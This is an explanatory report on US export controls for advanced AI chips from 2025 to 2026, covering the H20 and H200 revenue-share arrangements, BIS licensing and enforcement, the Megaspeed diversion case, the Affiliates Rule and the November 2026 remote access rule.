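The Commerce Department addressed model weights again in June 2026, but without issuing a general rule. According to the Compliance Podcast Network, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, and an AI developer took down its latest models in response. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026) described this as a power to impose export controls on specific models. Sending a letter is faster than issuing a regulation, but other developers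 cannot read the letter to learn what is controlled.

BIS returned to general rules for data centres with the remote access rule of 16 November 2026. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### The H20 and the 15 per cent arrangement

While BIS was dropping the worldwide rule, the administration was deciding what Nvidia could sell directly to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 update. The chip's total processing performance is about 2,370, just below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the 2023 rule. It has much less processing power than the H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In a late-2025 TaiwanPlus interview, *How Export Controls Became Washington’s Favorite National Security Tool*, Wolf cited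 Nvidia as an example of how companies lawfully design products around such thresholds.

The administration first restricted the H20 and then changed its mind:

1. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia and AMD "is informed" letters. Nvidia now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip was below the general thresholds.
2. In July the administration said it would approve the sales as part of a deal with Beijing. It had also just lifted a licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).
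3. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He had first asked for 20 per cent. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

Some BIS lawyers learned of the payments from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Thea Kendler, who held Wolf's old job under President Biden, told the publication she was "speechless". She and other former officials pointed to ECRA, which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on articles exported from a state.

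Trump defended the sales by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had an equivalent. He said he wanted the payment in return for releasing Nvidia from the restriction. His remarks were not a legal defence, and Commerce did not answer the publication's questions. One BIS official said that the licences themselves contained no payment condition. The government might therefore argue that it charged no licence fee, but the payment is hard to separate from the permission given Trump's own account.

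Dong (2026), a lawyer at an advocacy group, wrote in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the government could answer the constitutional objection by arguing that Nvidia's H20s are not exports from a state, because they come from Taiwan and need never enter the United States. Dong replied that the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the question.

Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue over a deal that reopened the Chinese market. Dong argued that others could sue, including AI companies whose Chinese competitors would get the chips. ECRA blocks most lawsuits against BIS, but she argued that courts can still act when an agency violates a clear prohibition in the statute.

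The former officials also worried that if the government earns money from licences, agencies will have a reason to approve sales that harm security. In the TaiwanPlus interview, Wolf called recent deals with Beijing over rare earth minerals and the affiliates of Entity List companies unprecedented. Those deals also made export controls part of trade negotiations, but they did not involve payments by companies, so his remark does not show what he thinks of Nvidia's 15 per cent payment.

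### The H200 and the 25 per cent tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy to match, so that it would consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

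The rule limited China to at most half as many chips as American customers bought, and required Nvidia to certify that there were enough H200s in the United States before it shipped any. Chinese buyers had to show adequate security procedures and could not use the chips for military purposes. In BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser to Biden, objected that the terms would create a lot of work for Commerce and depend on the Chinese buyers. China's policy of military-civil fusion also makes the ban on military use hard to check.

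The government also changed how it would collect its share, which rose to 25 per cent. The chips must now travel from Taiwan to the United States for independent testing before they go to China. A proclamation of 14 January put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of these chips but exempted nearly all that stay in the country. Dong argued that, in practice, the tariff falls only on chips that the government requires to pass through the United States on their way to China.

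This gives the government a better answer to the ECRA objection, because customs officers collect the money under a tariff law, separately from any licence application. But it weakens the answer to the constitutional objection, because H200s sold under this policy leave from American soil, and the government can no longer say that they were never exported from a state. Dong also doubted that the tariff law applies, because it lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, and these chips are imported only to be exported again.

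The arrangement was slow to produce revenue. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### Exporting the American AI stack

The Trump administration wanted to increase sales to most other countries. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and technical standards) to countries that join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued with the plan required Commerce to set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The companies must still follow export control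 rules.

The diffusion rule had also favoured friendly countries, but it was meant to keep the largest clusters among close partners. The exports programme is meant to make more countries depend on American technology before a competitor can supply them.

On the ITIF podcast, Wolf repeated his argument that US-only controls send business to foreign competitors. The argument supports the administration's concern about losing markets, but Wolf's remedy is joint controls, and he was not commenting on the exports programme. His argument also depends on foreign buyers having another supplier. For AI chips, one alternative is Huawei, whose Ascend chips BIS had warned companies not to use.

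Export promotion also depends on BIS, which runs the controls. Chips for the Middle East still need licences under the 2023 rules, so a sale that another part of Commerce promotes may have to wait for BIS approval. By April 2026 licensing delays, staff losses and a lack of policy direction at BIS were threatening the export push, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026).

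## Licensing, enforcement and remote access to chips

The licensing delays of early 2026 were at BIS, but BIS does not decide applications alone. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can each object. In May 2024 Wolf told the US-China commission what happens when they disagree:

1. Staff at the four departments review the application. If they agree, BIS issues or refuses the licence.
2. If they disagree, the case can go to the Operating Committee, a group of more senior career officials, whose chair makes a decision.
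3. A department that rejects the chair's decision can take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries from the four departments have one vote each.
4. A department that loses there can appeal to a cabinet-level board and then to the president. Wolf suspects that no case has reached the president for decades.

In fiscal 2021 BIS processed 41,446 applications. Of these, 568 (1.4 per cent) went to the Operating Committee and 80 went on to the Advisory Committee. Wolf chaired the Advisory Committee from 2010 to 2017 and said that almost all its licensing decisions were unanimous.

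Wolf concludes that the other departments either agreed to every licence BIS has issued or chose not to escalate it. A department may object to a licence but not escalate it because its officials expect to lose and do not want to use up an assistant secretary's time. The 2021 figures also cover all goods and all countries, so they are weak evidence about AI chips for China, where disagreement is more likely.

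Wolf defends the arrangement as a safeguard. He argues that if outside pressure improperly influenced one agency, the others would stop the licence. For the same reason, he opposes giving any single agency a veto or the power to issue licences over the others' objections.

Depending on the type of export, the regulations set a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. The regulations do not define these terms, so Wolf offered his own reading. Under a presumption of approval, the government has to give a reason to refuse, such as signs that the goods will be diverted. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant and any agencies supporting it have to convince all the other agencies that the buyer and the use are acceptable.

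### What approval rates can show

Nazak Nikakhtar, a Commerce official in the first Trump administration, and a January 2024 House report argued that BIS licensing favours business. Critics of BIS often point to the large share of applications it approves.

Wolf replies that the approval rate will always be high, because companies rarely apply for licences they expect the government to refuse. Suppose US companies could make 100 sales, but 40 would plainly break the published policy, so the companies apply only for the other 60. If BIS approves 57 of those, its approval rate is 95 per cent, although only 57 of the 100 sales go ahead. Wolf says the State Department approves most applications to export military equipment for the same reason. In his view, a rate below 90 per cent suggests that the government is applying a stricter policy than the one it published.

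He also objects when people call a licence a "waiver" of the controls. A licence requirement always covers more sales than the government intends to refuse, since otherwise it would be an embargo. Officials want to review a sale before it happens because they may know things about the buyer that the exporter does not. A licence is therefore evidence that the sale fits US policy. Wolf told lawmakers who dislike the results to change the policy openly in the regulations instead of attacking individual decisions. He also defended his own profession, saying that a lawyer who advises a company on what the rules do not cover is helping it comply, not helping it evade them.

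Wolf is right that a high approval rate does not show that BIS is lax, but it does not show that BIS is strict enough either. If the published policy is lenient, companies will apply to make riskier sales and officials can properly approve them. Licensing could then favour business even if every decision followed the rules. To settle the question, someone would have to find out what happened to the goods after they were shipped and whether refusals stopped buyers from getting similar goods.

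### What BIS lacks

Wolf headed one section of his May 2023 House testimony "Resources Resources Resources". He said that the licensing system was already over capacity, and that every new rule needs people to write and explain it, process applications and catch violations. BIS's budget had grown under the first Trump administration, but its 2024 request for export control work was flat once Wolf excluded basic operations such as IT and a separate programme on technology supply chains. A year later he told the commission that the agencies' export control staff was not much larger than in his time, despite a dramatically larger mission. BIS has since lost staff.

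Wolf said BIS needs to hire engineers and scientists who understand emerging technologies, though they can earn more in industry. It also needs data scientists, particularly ones who can read foreign languages, and software engineers who can turn commercial and government data into tools for investigators. Without these people, he warned, buying more data would only add to the enforcement team's work. He cited an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that $25 million a year for five years would significantly improve enforcement and make licensing faster and more accurate.

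Wolf says BIS's office for training companies is also extremely small. He served as an independent compliance officer monitoring a large US company after it settled export control violations, and he described the systems that prevent accidental violations as difficult and expensive to run.

In both years Wolf asked Congress to fund a Commerce office to study whether export controls work, similar to one the Treasury was setting up for sanctions. The Commerce office would examine whether a control stops the target from getting the item from any country, whether foreign companies sell substitutes, and how the control affects US industry over time. Its reports could be used to test Wolf's claims about lost American jobs as well as his critics' claims.

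### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chip smugglers do not have to deceive a licensing officer if the first sale needs no licence. A company in Southeast Asia can buy AI servers, tell the seller they are for its own data centre, and then resell them to another company that sends them to China. The manufacturer may never deal with the final buyer. In 2023 and 2024, Wolf urged the United States and its allies to investigate such cases together and share more data, with particular attention to distributors and resellers. He said new rules are "wildly less effective" without strong data analysis and enforcement.

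The most prominent recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has confirmed investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

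The US government's handling of the case has become a separate controversy. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given permission. The inquiry then stalled, according to a summary of the newspaper's account in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

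Commerce and the Justice Department gave their own chronology in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents checked the company's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

According to both accounts, the case moved to the Justice Department, which is normal if investigators suspect a crime. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026). The transfer does not explain the delay, because the government can blacklist a company without a conviction. Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off 17 months before the blacklisting. Agencies sometimes wait to avoid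 alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the site checks.

Anonymous officials have complained about delay, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

The broader allegations rely more on former employees. In CBS's November article *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. On 3 December CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips allegedly sent to China had nearly stopped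 in 2025 and that frustrated investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

If these allegations are true, they show a limit of the safeguard Wolf described in 2024. Other departments can stop Commerce from issuing a licence, but they do not vote on whether its investigators pursue a case. Wolf told the House in 2023 that BIS was almost unique among export control agencies in combining licensing, policy and enforcement in one bureau. This arrangement can help investigators learn from licensing officers, but it also puts both under the same political leadership.

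### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

Listed companies can also get around the Entity List through their subsidiaries. Its restrictions traditionally applied only to the company named on the list, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS adds the shares of different listed owners together, so the rule covers a business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

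The rule closes a gap, but exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and owners can hide their shares behind other companies. Wolf had raised a related problem in 2024, when he asked for a public report on how Chinese laws about data security, counter-espionage and foreign sanctions affect companies' ability to comply with US rules and the US government's ability to judge whether goods will be diverted. He had also told the House in 2023 that BIS needed more people to evaluate listed companies and their affiliates.

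In November 2025 BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year as part of a trade truce with China. Wolf called this and other deals with Beijing unprecedented in late 2025. He told the commission in 2024 that the Entity List's effectiveness has to be judged almost company by company, because BIS has listed very different companies for very different reasons.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

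Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Unlike the suspected smuggling, such rentals were generally legal until November 2026.

A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia sends data and instructions over the internet and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing such computing capacity was not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could use on an American server but could not download.

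Under the export controls, a Chinese company needed a licence to put advanced AI chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could train a model without a licence by renting the same chips from another company's data centre there.

Wolf told lawmakers to change rules they dislike. He was not talking about cloud computing, but the House took that approach when it passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. BIS then issued its own regulation, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

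The rule mostly controls the chips a data centre uses, not the rental service. Under its main test, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million in total processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent based in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators have to count data centres together if they are networked to work as one.

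The rule also applies if the data centre changes its customers later. An operator that buys chips for local companies and then starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case.

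There are further provisions in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026):

- **Diversion risk.** Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports.
- **Recommendation systems.** The remote access control does not cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.
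- **Chip factories.** Foreign factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip if its designer is linked to a restricted country.
- **The diffusion rule.** BIS formally rescinded it, 18 months after announcing that it would. This also removed the control on model weights.

In the earlier example of a Malaysian data centre that wants to buy 5,000 H100s and rent them to a Chinese company, the seller now needs a licence for two reasons. Malaysia is one of the five countries, and the chips have a total processing performance of about 79 million, well above the threshold. If the data centre rented only 700 of the chips to Chinese customers, it would stay below the threshold, but the seller would still need a licence because the data centre is in Malaysia.

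The rule is therefore much stricter than the catch-all guidance of May 2025. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, but it would be hard to train one large model that way. Data centres also have to trace their customers' indirect owners, the same difficulty that exporters face under the Affiliates Rule.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had exploited such loopholes for years. Morrison Foerster's lawyers were more critical, writing that BIS had made contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. They said these claims could expose data centre operators to penalties for deals they had thought were allowed. The public can comment on the rule until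 19 January 2027.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This differs from the usual process, as Wolf described it in 2024, in which the other departments contribute their expertise and BIS turns the consensus into rules that companies can understand and officials can enforce.

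### Sanctions and limits on investment

An export control that covers remote access still limits only what a Chinese company can get from abroad. It does not stop American investors from funding the company or American customers from buying its products. Wolf told the commission in 2024 that export controls have inherent limits as a response to China's military use of commercial technology, and that the planned restrictions on outbound investment would too.

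Sanctions can go further than export controls because they apply to dealings with a company regardless of the product. In their strictest form, the Treasury freezes a company's US assets and bars Americans from doing business with it. A company on the Entity List can still sell to American customers and receive payment. Wolf pointed out that, apart from investment controls, the Treasury had not created sanctions against Chinese companies for taking part in military-civil fusion or supporting the Russian military.

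An American fund that buys a stake in a Chinese AI company can help it grow with money and business contacts, even if the fund exports no chips or technology. In an August 2023 notice, the Treasury proposed restricting outbound investment in advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. Wolf cited the notice because its reasons closely matched those for the chip controls, including faster military decisions, code-breaking and mass surveillance. The resulting rule, which took effect in January 2025, banned some investments in these fields in China and required Americans to report others.

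Wolf's proposed special envoy would also help develop new powers to sanction Chinese companies that act against the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. Governments would use these powers where export controls would not work or would do more harm than good.
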